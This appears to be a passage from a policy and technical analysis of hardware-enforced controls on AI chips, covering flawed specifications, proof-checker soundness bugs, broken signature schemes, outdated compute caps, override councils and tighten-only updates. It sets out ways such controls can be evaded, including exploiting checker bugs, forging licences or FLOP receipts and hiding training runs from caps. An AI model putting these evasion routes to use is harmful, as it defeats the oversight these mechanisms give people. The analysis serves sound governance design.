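Even when every assumption is true, the specification can fail to express what people wanted. The developer who stops at the compute cap and feeds the partly trained model back in as data exploits this kind of mistake. The chip counts every operation correctly and still allows the run.

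Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) accept this limit in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, which presents a design close to Tegmark and Omohundro's. They write that enforcement cannot repair an agreement with the wrong terms. In their design, a program called the Airlock carries out an AI agent's action only if the agent proves that the action complies with a contract. Their example is a travel agency's agent that may only book hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. No formula can determine whether a hotel suits a family, so the two parties choose an AI model and a prompt when they sign the contract, and the model's rating counts as the truth. If the model gives a terrible hotel an 8, the agent may still book it, with a valid proof that it kept to the contract.

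The travel contract lasts at most 30 days, which limits the harm a bad rating model can do. A chip with a permanent rule against "dangerous" training runs might need a similar model to classify runs, and the chip would have to use that same model for as long as it worked.

### Checkers that accept false proofs

A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a proof of a false statement. If it accepts even one, such as a proof that 0 = 1, anyone who has that proof can use it to prove anything else, including that a dangerous program is safe.

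Lean is a widely used language for formal proofs, and its *kernel* is the core program that checks whether a proof is valid. On 22 July 2026, its developers fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had discovered with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, according to Lean's release notes (2026). Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, then one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The disproof was invalid, but the kernel accepted it. Kiran Gopinathan traced the bug on 28 July, and the developers had a fix ready an hour after he reported it.

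Careful users run a second, independent checker to catch this kind of error, but the false disproof got past that too. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026), on the site of Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in the kernel and one in a checker called nanoda. The nanoda bug already had a fix, so only a copy at least a week old would accept the proof. De Moura says independent checking still works as long as people keep both programs up to date. They couldn't do that on a chip that stored both checkers in read-only memory.

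More bugs came to light over the following weeks, bringing the total to eight in less than eight weeks. Lean's August release notes (2026) list five confirmed soundness problems, including the two from July. Two of the five affected even people who followed the recommended procedure for checking possibly dishonest proofs. Lean's September notes (2026) add three more. Daniel Selsam at OpenAI found all three using the company's internal models, and Nanoda also accepted a false proof based on one of them.

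Lean also had a flaw outside its kernel, in how it handled text. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fake proof that Lean marked as correct because of this flaw. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Guard Checker Trusts Corrupted Recursive Tree After Transport* describes a flaw in the part of Rocq that checks recursive definitions. Rocq is an older proof system, which the developers of Verdi and Chapar used when it was still called Coq.

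None of this means that ordinary Lean proofs are wrong. Selsam's three bugs, for instance, need an input built on purpose, so they matter only to people who check proofs from a source they don't trust. Enforcement hardware is meant for that situation, since the proofs would come from an AI system or an owner who may want to get around the rules. In Brossard (2026), *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, a security advisory on the July flaw, de Moura says "This is going to keep happening" and adds that AI systems are very good at exploiting such bugs.

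A checker on a chip could be much simpler than Lean's kernel. Several of the bugs were in features that make Lean more convenient or faster, such as its handling of nested data types and its caching of earlier comparisons. The 300-line Metamath checker that Tegmark and Omohundro cite lacks such features, so there are fewer places where it could have a bug. But one of Selsam's bugs was in the memory-management software underneath the kernel, and even a tiny checker has to run on something that could also have bugs.

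The speed of the repairs is the strongest argument here against making the rules permanent. Brossard notes that if companies had used Lean proofs to certify a security product, the assurance would be void until somebody rechecked the proofs with a corrected kernel. For software, that means installing an update and running the check again. A checker that had the July bug and could not be updated would have kept accepting proofs that 0 = 1.

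### Broken cryptography

Enforcement hardware relies on signatures for licences and FLOP receipts as well as updates. If someone learns to forge these signatures, the device will accept fake licences, receipts and updates.

HAWK is a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Its designers entered it in a selection process that NIST opened in 2022, and it survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in that branch of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the work needed to recover a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.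 HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, the day after publication (The Hacker News, 2026).

This did no damage, because nobody had deployed HAWK and the larger versions are still impractical to break. NIST runs a long public competition to catch such problems early. The same thing had happened before with SIKE, a scheme that researchers broke completely in an hour on a laptop. A careful chip designer would have waited for a finished standard. Still, two years of expert review was not enough to rule out the problem, and many algorithms get less.

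In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that tests of unreleased models had led each of them to flaws in some cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. These flaws are as old as the methods themselves, because they lie in the mathematics. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and NIST's new quantum-resistant standards are unaffected because they use different mathematics. Even so, both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, instead of several years from now.

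A company can do that because its servers run software, but a chip can't if its fixed root can verify only an older kind of signature. Giving the chip a new key wouldn't help, since the weakness is in the algorithm. Someone who could forge that signature could issue licences to every chip of that design, as well as any updates the chips accept.

Making the whole ruleset permanent removes only part of this risk. A forger could not change the rules, but could still send false FLOP receipts and hide most of a training run from a permanent cap. A device that checks only mathematical proofs would be less exposed, but most useful rules are about events outside the proof, which the device learns of through signed messages.

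Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reports that the two companies are also restricting access to their cryptographic research. This secrecy gives people time to switch to another algorithm before attackers work out the same thing, but a chip whose algorithm cannot be changed will still be exposed when they do.

Dalrymple asked in 2025 for the best available quantum-resistant hardware in every device, because owners might need it before the device wore out. The events of 2026 support that advice, although HAWK was itself a quantum-resistant scheme. They also make relying on one algorithm for many years look riskier. According to Anthropic, language models went within a year from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that human experts had missed for years. A designer who burns an algorithm into a chip today is relying on it to withstand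 the models of 2031.

### A limit that no longer tracks danger

A compute cap is a proxy for how dangerous the resulting AI system will be, which is harder to measure. The proxy becomes less reliable as methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language model performance had been halving about every eight months.

If that continued for the five years a chip might stay in service, developers would need about 180 times less compute for the same result. A training run just under a permanent cap of 10^26 FLOP would then produce a model as capable as one that needed about 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP when the chip was sold. The chip would still enforce the cap, but the cap would allow systems far more capable than intended.

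A permanent rule can include a cap that changes on a schedule, such as halving every eight months by the device's own clock. But the schedule has to be right, and Epoch's uncertainty range for the halving time ran from about five months to fourteen. After five years, caps based on those two figures would differ by a factor of roughly 200. The cap could easily end up far too loose, or so tight that it blocks harmless work.

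Danger can also come from something the rule doesn't measure. The attack on HAWK took $100,000 worth of running a model that Anthropic had already trained, which a cap on training runs does not count. Dalrymple's list of possible rules includes limits on how much anyone may run a model, and special tests for training that uses biological sequences or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Anyone choosing a permanent list would have to guess which of these will matter. In mid-2025, a list of dangerous abilities could reasonably have left out cryptanalysis, since models were still bad at it.

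This seems the hardest of the five errors for supporters of permanent rules to answer. Better testing can expose a flawed checker before it ships, but nobody can test a number against methods that don't exist yet.

### Rules that people come to reject

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that the highest level of their system might encode basic human values. This raises an old objection to permanent laws, that one generation has no right to bind the next. Thomas Jefferson made it in a 1789 letter to James Madison. Jefferson calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and concluded that every law and constitution should expire after that long. Madison replied that laws that kept expiring would weaken government and make property insecure. He also thought that the living owe something to the dead for what the dead had built.

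Making a rule permanent can lock in a serious wrong, as the United States nearly did with slavery. In March 1861 Congress approved the Corwin Amendment, which would have barred any later amendment from giving Congress the power to abolish slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it, and the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in December 1865.

If the Corwin Amendment had been ratified, a later generation could still have ignored it, because a constitution works only while people obey it. Enforcement hardware removes that option, because a device would keep applying a rule even if everyone affected, including the people who wrote it, now agreed it was wrong.

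However, AI chips don't last nearly as long as constitutions. A rule outlives its chip only if someone builds it into the next one, so a bad value in a single generation of chips would lose most of its effect within a decade. The objection is much stronger for machines that last for decades, or for a system in which existing devices would stop anyone from making successors with different rules.

Government policy can change a lot within a few years. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, less than 15 months later. If chipmakers had built that requirement permanently into chips in 2023, it would still be operating in many data centres now, even though the government has revoked it.

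Supporters of fixed rules can also reply that binding future generations is sometimes the purpose of a rule. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would remove the protection of human dignity, and few Germans see this as tyranny by an earlier generation. The next generation is unlikely to resent a narrow ban on something that almost everyone regards as a catastrophe, such as making a pandemic virus, but is much more likely to resent a broad statement of human values.

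### Three products that nobody could patch

Permanent mistakes are familiar in consumer hardware and on blockchains, so there is some evidence of what happens next.

In September 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX published a flaw in Apple's *boot memory*, the read-only code that a phone runs first when it starts. Every iPhone from the 4S (2011) to the X (2017) had the flaw. Apple could not repair the phones it had already sold, and the only complete fix was to buy a newer model. Apple's cheapest iPhone at the time, the $449 iPhone 8, had the flaw, and the cheapest one without it cost $599. Apple kept selling the iPhone 8 until the following April.

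The flaw did little harm to most people because an attacker needed physical access to the phone and had to repeat the attack after every restart, and a separate security processor still protected data behind the passcode. Many owners welcomed the flaw because it let them run software that Apple forbids. Enforcement hardware would also restrict its owner, who could have a similar motive to exploit a flaw and would have constant physical access to the device.

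A YubiKey is a small device that people plug into a computer to prove who they are. Its maker, Yubico, made the firmware impossible to update so that no attacker could alter it. In September 2024 the security company NinjaLab revealed a flaw in a cryptographic library that YubiKeys used, made by the chipmaker Infineon. Someone with specialised equipment who got hold of a key could copy a secret from it. According to NinjaLab, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 high-level security certifications.

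Yubico had stopped using the library in new keys that May, but older keys will always have the flaw. A replacement costs about $50, and its owner has to register it with every account. A thief would need both the key and laboratory equipment, so many people could reasonably keep using their old keys. An organisation with determined enemies had more reason to replace its keys, but replacing thousands of them would be expensive.

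The third case is Liquity V2, a lending service that runs as smart contracts on Ethereum. Its developers gave up all power to change the contracts. It launched on 23 January 2025, according to The Block's *Liquity Stability Pool urges users to close positions* (2025), and 20 days later the team learned of a possible flaw in the pools where users deposit money. According to Liquity's *V2 Redeployment Updates* (2025), the team confirmed the problem the next day but could not fix the running contracts or switch them off. It could only urge depositors to withdraw their money immediately, and later advised borrowers to close their loans too.

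The team wrote a corrected version within about ten days and first planned to release it in mid-March. Instead it held a five-week public contest, in which more than 800 researchers looked for further flaws, and paid for several new audits. The new contracts went live on 19 May, 96 days after the first warning. When the team confirmed the flaw, it knew of no user who had lost money. Other groups had launched copies of the service that could still be changed, and Liquity noted that those groups would be able to patch them directly. Users of such a contract do not have to move to a new one, because the developers can repair it in place, though a waiting period might delay the repair.

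Liquity made the new version permanent as well. Its developers had just experienced the drawbacks of permanence and still thought it worthwhile, at least for a service whose users want proof that nobody can tamper with their money.

The withdrawal went smoothly because Liquity's users stood to lose from the flaw and so had a reason to leave. Most people with a faulty phone or security key also have a reason to stop using it. But an AI company whose chips have a loophole in their training cap gains from the flaw, and a request to stop using the chips would give it a good reason to buy more of them.

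### What it would take to replace AI chips

Fixing a flaw in the permanent part of an AI chip means replacing the chip with a new generation of hardware. Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years for introducing flexHEG would also apply to a repair, because designers would again have to change all the leading chips and then wait for the old ones to become outdated. Even the low end is about 14 times as long as Liquity took.

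Petrie and Aarne call the design time a rough estimate, because Nvidia does not publish its schedules. Some of their sources suggest that a major change takes about three years. A small correction to a mask might be quicker. The design time begins only when the manufacturer starts work, so any time spent discovering the flaw or arguing about the remedy adds to the delay. Unless the factory stops production in the meantime, it keeps making faulty chips.

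Old chips lose their importance mainly because new ones soon outnumber them. If the world's supply of computing power grew more slowly, for example because data centres ran short of electricity, the faulty chips would matter for longer.

Displaced chips also remain useful. They become too weak for the largest training runs of the day, but they can still do everything they could when new, and better methods let their owners do more with them. A loophole that allowed a dangerous model in 2027 would allow a more dangerous one on the same chips in 2034.

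There are faster remedies, but each has a drawback. If the guarantee processor is on a replaceable network card, owners can swap the card and keep the chip, but Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker may find add-on parts easier to separate from the chip. If the chips need licences, the issuer can stop renewing them, which ends the danger within months but also stops all legitimate work on those chips. Licensing also requires giving someone the power to switch the chips off, which supporters of permanent rules wanted to avoid. A government could order a recall, but it would again have to rely on inspectors and penalties.

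### Could AI get the first version right?

Dalrymple and Omohundro both expect AI to greatly reduce the labour of formal verification. Dalrymple argues that making software without exploitable bugs takes a great deal of labour, such as proving that Nvidia's drivers are correct, but no new mathematics. AI could do much of that labour. He thinks that once attackers and defenders are both as capable as they can be, "the defender just wins" in software. Omohundro expects that AI systems will soon be able to produce designs together with proofs of their safety, quickly and at low cost. If they are right, designers could make the first version of a device good enough that it would rarely need correction.

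This argument is partly convincing. Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the protocols, which had been verified by human labour alone. The AI models that broke Lean's kernel in 2026 helped its developers, because each false proof led to a repair. A chip designer could let the strongest models attack a checker for a year before the chip is manufactured. Anthropic also recommends AI review for new cryptographic designs. A first version from 2028 should therefore have far fewer bugs than one from 2024, which strengthens the case for making small, simple parts permanent.

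Still, a proof shows only that a design meets its specification. AI can also help by searching for cases where the specification allows something nobody wanted, but a person has to recognise those cases as unwanted. Ciliberto and colleagues make this task easier by asking people to specify bad outcomes instead of forbidden actions. For a self-driving car, stating that it must not crash is much easier than listing every situation in which braking or steering would cause a crash. In their design, the AI agent has to work out when those actions would cause a crash and prove its answer.

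That proof still depends on a model of how the car and the road behave, and somebody has to vouch for the model. For AI training, even the bad outcome is hard to state. "This run will not produce a model that helps to make biological weapons" has no agreed formal definition, and a proof about an easier substitute would not cover the cases where the substitute differs from the original claim.

Attackers also have more time than designers do. A correct proof stays correct, but the assumptions around it have to withstand whatever people and AI systems learn over the life of the chip. The owner of a chip that ships in 2027 can attack it in 2032 with newer AI models than its designers had for testing it.

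Dalrymple wants both the rules and the procedure for changing them to stay open to updates, so his design does not rely on a perfect first version. This is consistent with his confidence in verification, because bug-free software would still enforce a bad policy perfectly.

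## How reliable must a fixed checker be before an override does more harm than good?

An *override* is an update authority's power to set aside or replace a checker's decisions. It can correct a faulty checker, but anyone who captures it can force a wrong decision even when the checker works. Once the checker is reliable enough, the system is safer without an override. In *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (Buterin, 2025), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin modelled where that threshold lies for blockchain systems, whose designers already face this choice.

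### Buterin's model

A *rollup* processes transactions away from the main Ethereum blockchain, where they cost less, and sends the results back. Contracts on Ethereum hold the users' money and release it only after a checker accepts those results. An attacker who gets a false result past the checker could steal everything, so some rollups give a *security council*, a group of keyholders, the power to step in. Buterin compares three arrangements:

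- **Full control:** any four of seven council members can overturn the checker, so its decisions are only advice.
- **6-of-8 override:** the checker decides unless six of eight council members agree to overrule it.
- **No override:** the checker's decision stands.

In the model, each council member has an independent 10% chance of being "broken", which covers stolen keys, lost keys and bribery. A broken member signs things they shouldn't and fails to sign things they should. The checker fails with probability *p*.

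Under full control, the rollup fails if at least four of the seven members are broken. The probability of this is 0.2728% by the binomial formula, regardless of the checker's reliability.

The 6-of-8 override can fail in two ways. If the checker fails, the council needs six working members to correct it, so three broken members are enough to prevent a rescue. The chance of that is 3.81%. If the checker works, six broken members can still overrule it, and the chance of that is 0.00234%. The total is

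3.81% × *p* + 0.00234% × (1 − *p*).

With no override, the rollup fails with probability *p*.

| Checker fails (*p*) | Full control | 6-of-8 override | No override | Safest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.27% | 0.38% | 10% | Full control |
| 1% | 0.27% | 0.040% | 1% | 6-of-8 override |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.0061% | 0.1% | 6-of-8 override |
| 0.01% | 0.27% | 0.0027% | 0.01% | 6-of-8 override |
| 0.001% | 0.27% | 0.0024% | 0.001% | No override |

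Setting the expressions equal shows that the 6-of-8 override beats full control when *p* is below about 7.1%. Removing the override is best only when *p* is below about 0.0024%, or one in 41,000. The override works best across the wide range in between because the council can overrule a bad checker 96% of the time but very rarely has enough broken members to overrule a good one.

Buterin concludes that full control is almost never justified. He also warns against removing the override too early, especially if that takes effort away from improving the checker. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* (2025) rates rollups from stage 0 (full control) to stage 2 (no override). The rating measures who has control, and L2BEAT says a team can easily launch a very unsafe system at stage 2. L2BEAT also calls the probabilities in Buterin's model subjective.

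### How much depends on the assumptions

The 10% figure is an assumption, and the threshold for removing the override is extremely sensitive to it.

| Chance that a member is broken | 6-of-8 override beats full control when *p* is below | No override beats 6-of-8 when *p* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.3% | 0.00004% |
| 10% | 7.1% | 0.0024% |
| 20% | 16% | 0.15% |

Forcing a wrong decision takes six broken members, so doubling each member's risk multiplies the chance of this by roughly 2^6, or 64. The model also assumes that every broken member both signs the wrong thing and fails to sign the right one. If half of the 10% signed the wrong thing and the other half only failed to sign, the threshold would again be about 0.00004%. Both points suggest that a well-chosen council should keep its override for longer.

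Links between council members' failures matter even more, and they favour removing the override instead. Members may use the same software, live under the same government or accept bribes from the same person. Suppose that, besides the individual risks, there is a 0.1% chance that somebody captures the whole council at once. The threshold for removing the override then rises from 0.0024% to about 0.11%. If the chance of joint capture is 1%, the threshold is about 1%. So once joint capture is a realistic danger, the override should be removed when the checker is less likely to fail than the council is to be captured as a group. Buterin agrees that members' failures are linked, and says this makes it attractive to give the council less power. The rule that at least three of the eight members must come from outside the company behind the rollup is a partial defence, since the insiders cannot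 reach six votes alone.

The model also leaves out honest mistakes by the council. *Demystifying the Characteristics for Smart Contract Upgrades* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a faulty upgrade at Pike Finance, a service for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains. In April 2024 attackers exploited a bug to steal about $300,000. The team upgraded the contract to fix the bug, but the new version rearranged the stored data, which made the contract behave as if it had not yet been set up. A second attacker used that to install a malicious version and took $1.6 million.

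"No override" in Buterin's scheme is less permanent than a checker in read-only memory. Under L2BEAT's rules for stage 2, ordinary upgrades are still allowed if users get at least 30 days to leave first, and the council can act immediately when the checker provably contradicts itself, for example by accepting two conflicting proofs. A checker in read-only memory has neither remedy, so its *p* has to cover every flaw that anyone could exploit during its service life.

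### Several checkers instead of one

One way to lower *p* is to use several checkers. Suppose a device has three, each with an independent 1% chance of failing, and follows the majority. The chance that at least two fail is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%.

That failure rate is about 34 times lower than a single checker's, but on Buterin's figures it is still 12 times too high to justify removing the override. Each checker would need a failure rate of about 0.28% to reach the threshold.

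A device could instead require all three checkers to approve. A false proof would then get through only one time in a million, which is well below the threshold. But if each checker also had a 1% chance of wrongly refusing valid proofs, there would be a 3% chance of legitimate work being stopped, and on a permanent chip it could not resume.

These calculations assume that the checkers fail independently. If one in ten of each checker's failures came from a cause that all three shared, the chance of a majority failing would be about 0.12% instead of 0.03%. Shared code is an obvious cause. In May 2025 the Scroll Security Council, which oversees the Scroll rollup, had to repair its checker after a warning from the developers of Plonky3, a toolkit that other proof systems also use. Unrelated bugs can also make checkers fail on the same proof, as when Lean's kernel and the nanoda checker both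 accepted the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

Buterin's *A simple L2 security and finalization roadmap* (2025) adds that an attacker who finds a bug in one checker may keep it secret until they find a bug in another. This tactic works best against permanent hardware, where every bug the attacker finds stays usable. On an updatable system, somebody else may report the first bug and get it fixed while the attacker is still looking for the second.

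Buterin proposes combining three checkers that work in very different ways. One tests a mathematical proof, and another relies on a trusted execution environment. The third is "optimistic", meaning it accepts a result unless somebody successfully challenges it within seven days. If the first two both approve a result, it is final at once. If only one of them does, the result must also go seven days without a successful challenge.

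He derives this mix from three requirements for a system where any two votes decide:

1. Normal results should be final immediately, so the fast methods (proofs and trusted hardware) need two votes between them.
2. Nobody should be able to overrule a working proof system by capturing the council and the trusted hardware, so those two must have fewer than two votes between them.
3. Mathematical proof systems still have too many bugs to decide alone, so they must have fewer than two votes.

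The only solution is one vote each for the proof, the trusted hardware and the challenge process.

The third checker would be hard to copy on an AI chip, because challengers would need to see the computation, and AI companies keep their training runs secret. But a chip could still use checkers that work in different ways. A circuit that counts FLOP and a sensor that measures power use would be harder to fool with one trick than two FLOP counters.

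### What is *p* for a real checker?

On Buterin's figures, a checker can go without an override only if its failure rate is below 0.0024%, and nobody can show that by testing. By a statistical rule of thumb, *n* trials with no failures give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. Showing a rate below 0.0024% would therefore take about 123,000 comparable checkers with no failures.

The record of existing checkers suggests a much higher *p*. ZKsync Security Council's *Notice of 2026 Instant Upgrades* (2026) lists five emergency upgrades to the ZKsync rollup between January and August, all to its proof system or the circuits it uses. At least one fixed a soundness flaw, and another fixed a circuit so strict that it could block proofs of valid transactions. In April 2025, Scroll's council fixed a soundness flaw eight days after learning of it. According to the Scroll Security Council's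 *Scroll Mainnet Emergency Upgrade on 2025-04-25* (2025), two operations in one line of code were in the wrong order, so the circuit limited the highest part of a number to 8 bits instead of 6.

None of these flaws led to a known theft, so in the model's terms the checkers did not fail. But that is partly because the councils could repair the flaws. Otherwise, they would have stayed in place for attackers to find. Buterin's model uses the same *p* with and without an override, which makes removing the override look safer than it is. An override can also make a repair less urgent. Optimism's *Vulnerability disclosure* explains that its rollup could wait for a routine fix to one bug because the council could void any wrongly decided dispute in the meantime.

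In June 2026, attackers drained about $2.1 million from each of two old systems that lacked that protection. Both were built by Aztec, a company that develops private payments on Ethereum. The Block's *Aztec investigates $2 million exploit of deprecated payments product* (2026) reports that Aztec had retired the second system in 2022 and had no keys to stop it. The attacker could withdraw other people's money while passing the system's checks.

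These are all complicated programs, and a checker on a chip could be simpler. They are also cases that became public, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Still, so many flaws in about 18 months would be surprising if the systems' true *p* were one in 41,000.

*p* can also rise after a device ships. Kadianakis (2025) writes in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, for the Ethereum Foundation, that many proof systems relied on unproved mathematical conjectures, and that researchers have since disproved some of them. A system advertised at 100 bits of security might have only 80, which would make a false proof about a million times easier to forge. The Foundation set a deadline of the end of 2026 for reaching 128 bits without such conjectures.

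### How AI chips differ from rollups

Buterin models a checker's failure as a random event, but somebody has to find a flaw to exploit it. The chance that someone will find one is rising quickly. Zcash is a cryptocurrency that hides who pays whom. For four years, one part of it contained a flaw that would have let anyone create unlimited counterfeit coins without detection, and many of the world's best cryptographers missed it. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) reports that Taylor Hornby found it on 29 May 2026 with Anthropic's Opus 4.8, a model released the day before. Developers closed it within four days. They think it's unlikely that anyone exploited it earlier, but the coin's privacy features prevent them from ruling that out cryptographically.

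Counting on a flaw to stay hidden is risky for a chip that must last five years. As attackers' AI models improve, *p* gets closer to the probability that the checker contains any exploitable flaw.

The model also treats all failures as equally bad, which may not be true for AI chips. The threshold for removing the override would rise about tenfold, to 0.024%, if capture did ten times as much harm as a failed checker, and would fall to 0.00024% if a failed checker were ten times worse. Either failure could allow an unrestricted training run. Capture looks worse because a captured override could also disable other people's chips, but every owner who learns of a flaw in the checker can exploit it, and on permanent chips nobody can fix it.

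Some of Buterin's remedies are also riskier on chips. Under the 6-of-8 override, six people may not sign an urgent fix in time, so he suggests letting any single council member delay withdrawals for a week or two. That inconveniences a rollup's users, but a similar power over AI chips could let one approver stop a whole country's data centres for two weeks.

### How often people use the power to upgrade

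Giving up the ability to update might do little harm if people rarely used it. At first sight, data from Ethereum support this. A contract's code can't change, so developers who want to be able to upgrade it usually put a *proxy* in front of it. The proxy passes each request to a second contract, and an upgrade points the proxy at a new one. *Immutable in Principle, Upgradeable by Design* (Qasse, Hamdaqa and Jónsson, 2024) examined 44 million contracts and found that about 3%, or 1.3 million, were upgradeable in this way. It could find upgrades for only 4,397 of those, or 0.34%.

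Other studies give somewhat higher figures. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (Ebrahimi, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that 14.2% of about 50 million contracts were proxies and that 32.2% of those proxies allowed upgrades, or about 4.6% of all contracts. Liu and colleagues found that developers had upgraded 1.81% of 32,186 proxies with public code.

The low numbers are weak evidence about whether a checker needs an override, because most contracts on Ethereum are barely used. About 90% of the contract versions in Qasse and colleagues' data had a single transaction, usually the one that created them, and such contracts are rarely worth repairing. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that people use proxies more actively than other contracts, so a count that treats all contracts equally understates how much activity depends on upgradeable code.

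Qasse and colleagues probably also missed some upgrades. They searched for nine kinds of log message and found no upgrades under the second most common standard for upgradeable proxies. About 23% of the upgrades whose source code they could compare fixed a vulnerability. For enforcement hardware, one such repair could justify the power to update it, even if the authority never used that power again.

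### The value of waiting

An authority can give up an override later, but nobody can add one to a permanent chip. When a checker's reliability is uncertain, this is a reason to keep the override for now. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open *option value*.

Finding out how reliable a checker is before deciding whether to remove the override can greatly reduce the chance of failure. Suppose a new checker has a 90% chance of being excellent (*p* = 0.001%) and a 10% chance of being poor (*p* = 1%), and a 6-of-8 council has a 0.1% chance of joint capture over the device's life, on top of Buterin's other risks. The chance of failure is then about the same whether designers remove the override at the start (0.10%) or keep it forever (0.11%). If they could first find out which kind of checker they had, and remove the override only from an excellent one, the chance would fall to about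 0.015%. If finding out took a tenth of the device's life, with the risk spread evenly over time, the chance would be about 0.024%.

Tornado Cash's developers at first kept the ability to change their contracts, then destroyed it. A chip could do the same with an antifuse that permanently disables the override when someone burns it.

However, waiting is useful only if it reveals something. Zcash's developers learned little about their flaw in four uneventful years, but a deliberate search with a new AI model found it in a day. A trial period should therefore include a serious, well-funded attempt to break the checker.

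The harder problem is getting the council to give up the override. Somebody who captures the council during the trial will not vote to end their own power, and even honest members may find reasons to keep it. Designers could make the override expire on a fixed date, but it would then expire even if the trial had shown that the checker worked poorly.

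## Can updates be limited to making the rules stricter?

If an update authority might never agree to give up its power, designers could give it less power to begin with. The fixed root could accept only *tighten-only updates*, which can remove actions from those the device permits but cannot add any. Anyone who captured the authority could then make the rules stricter but not weaken them.

To put this exactly, let Allow(*R*) be the set of all actions that a ruleset *R* permits. An update is tighten-only if

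Allow(new) ⊆ Allow(old),

where ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. The two sets may be equal, so an update that only makes the checker faster also qualifies. The effect carries over from one update to the next. After a hundred tighten-only updates, the device still blocks everything that its original ruleset blocked.

This test has to be in the fixed root. If it were in ordinary firmware, a captured authority could remove it with one update and loosen the rules with the next. Petrie and Aarne note that specific commitments need a part of the device's logic that nobody can modify.

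The inclusion also has to hold in every situation, including those that arise after the update. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out a scheme for deciding when an AI agent, an AI model that acts through software tools, may carry out a high-risk action such as a bank transfer. Under its definition, a policy change is non-expanding only if the inclusion holds for every task, all possible evidence, every context and every time.

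When the test includes time, a ruleset that expires cannot be renewed without failing it. For example, if a ruleset blocks everything after 1 March, renewing it would permit actions in April that the old ruleset would have blocked. A tighten-only device would need to keep the expiry date in a separate licence. The ruleset would always require a current licence, and issuing a new one would not change that requirement.

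### Adding a condition and editing one

An update that adds a condition with "and" can never loosen the rules. Suppose the old ruleset requires A, and the new one requires both A and B. Any run that the new ruleset permits satisfies A, so the old ruleset permitted it too. Even if B is badly written or malicious, the worst it can do is block too much.

Restricting updates to stricter rules is much easier to build than the general limits on future rulesets that Petrie and colleagues judged infeasible for early devices. Those limits would require the root to interpret terms such as "backdoor". To ensure that updates only make the rules stricter, the root just has to run every rule it has ever accepted and permit only actions that pass them all.

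A new rule must not be able to interfere with the old ones, for example by resetting a counter that they read. Wu and colleagues require that evaluating the rules changes nothing outside the evaluation, uses only declared inputs and finishes within a set number of steps. If a rule crashes, the device must treat the crash as a refusal. The list of rules can only grow, so a device that gains one rule a month would be running 60 extra rules after five years, including some that no longer serve a purpose.

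Other edits may loosen the rules, even when they look minor:

- Deleting a ban loosens the rules, while deleting a permission tightens them.
- Changing the order can matter too. Suppose a device follows the first rule that applies, and the list starts with "block runs above 10^26 FLOP" followed by "permit anything a licensed hospital runs". Swapping the two lets hospitals exceed the cap.
- Reinterpreting a term can change what a rule covers. If "training run" no longer includes further training of an existing model, the cap stops applying to that work.
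- Replacing a rule loosens the ruleset unless the replacement blocks everything that the old rule blocked.

Wu and colleagues warn that a higher version number or a longer list of rules does not prove that a policy is stricter. They require "an appropriate validation procedure" for changes to a whole policy, but do not specify one. Their scheme also has a *root policy*, which everyday policies can add to but not override. Administrators can still replace the root policy, so its protection depends on their good behaviour.

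### A worked example

Suppose a chip permits training runs of up to 10^26 operations, and its authority is considering four updates. Two involve a capability test, which checks whether the model in training has dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon. The third addresses a bug that makes the chip count every operation twice, so that it actually stops runs at 5 × 10^25.

| Update | Newly permitted | Newly blocked | Accepted? |
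|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the cap to 10^25 | Nothing | Runs between 10^25 and 10^26 | Yes |
| Keep the cap and add a capability test | Nothing | Runs that fail the test | Yes |
| Raise the cap to 2 × 10^26 to correct the double counting | Runs between 5 × 10^25 and 10^26 | Nothing | No |
| Replace the cap with a capability test | Runs above 10^26 that pass the test | Smaller runs that fail the test | No |

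The third update would only restore what the designers intended, but the device has no record of their intentions. It can only compare what the two rulesets permit, and a thief who wanted to double the cap would send the same file. Repairing the counter would also fail, because it would allow runs that the chip now blocks.

Over-strict errors are therefore permanent on a tighten-only device. If the counter had missed half of all operations instead, the authority could repair it. Unfortunately, owners have the most reason to report over-strict errors.

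The fourth update is neither stricter nor looser overall. An authority might well want it, since a compute cap is only a rough proxy for danger. But if updates can only make the rules stricter, the authority can add the test but can't remove the cap, so a harmless run of 10^27 operations stays blocked however good the test becomes.

An update that makes the rules stricter can include exceptions, as long as they don't permit anything the old ruleset prohibited. For example, an update that lowers the cap from 10^26 to 10^25 could exempt medical research from the new cap, because the old ruleset already permitted medical runs between 10^25 and 10^26. It could not exempt medical research from all caps, because that would permit medical runs above 10^26.

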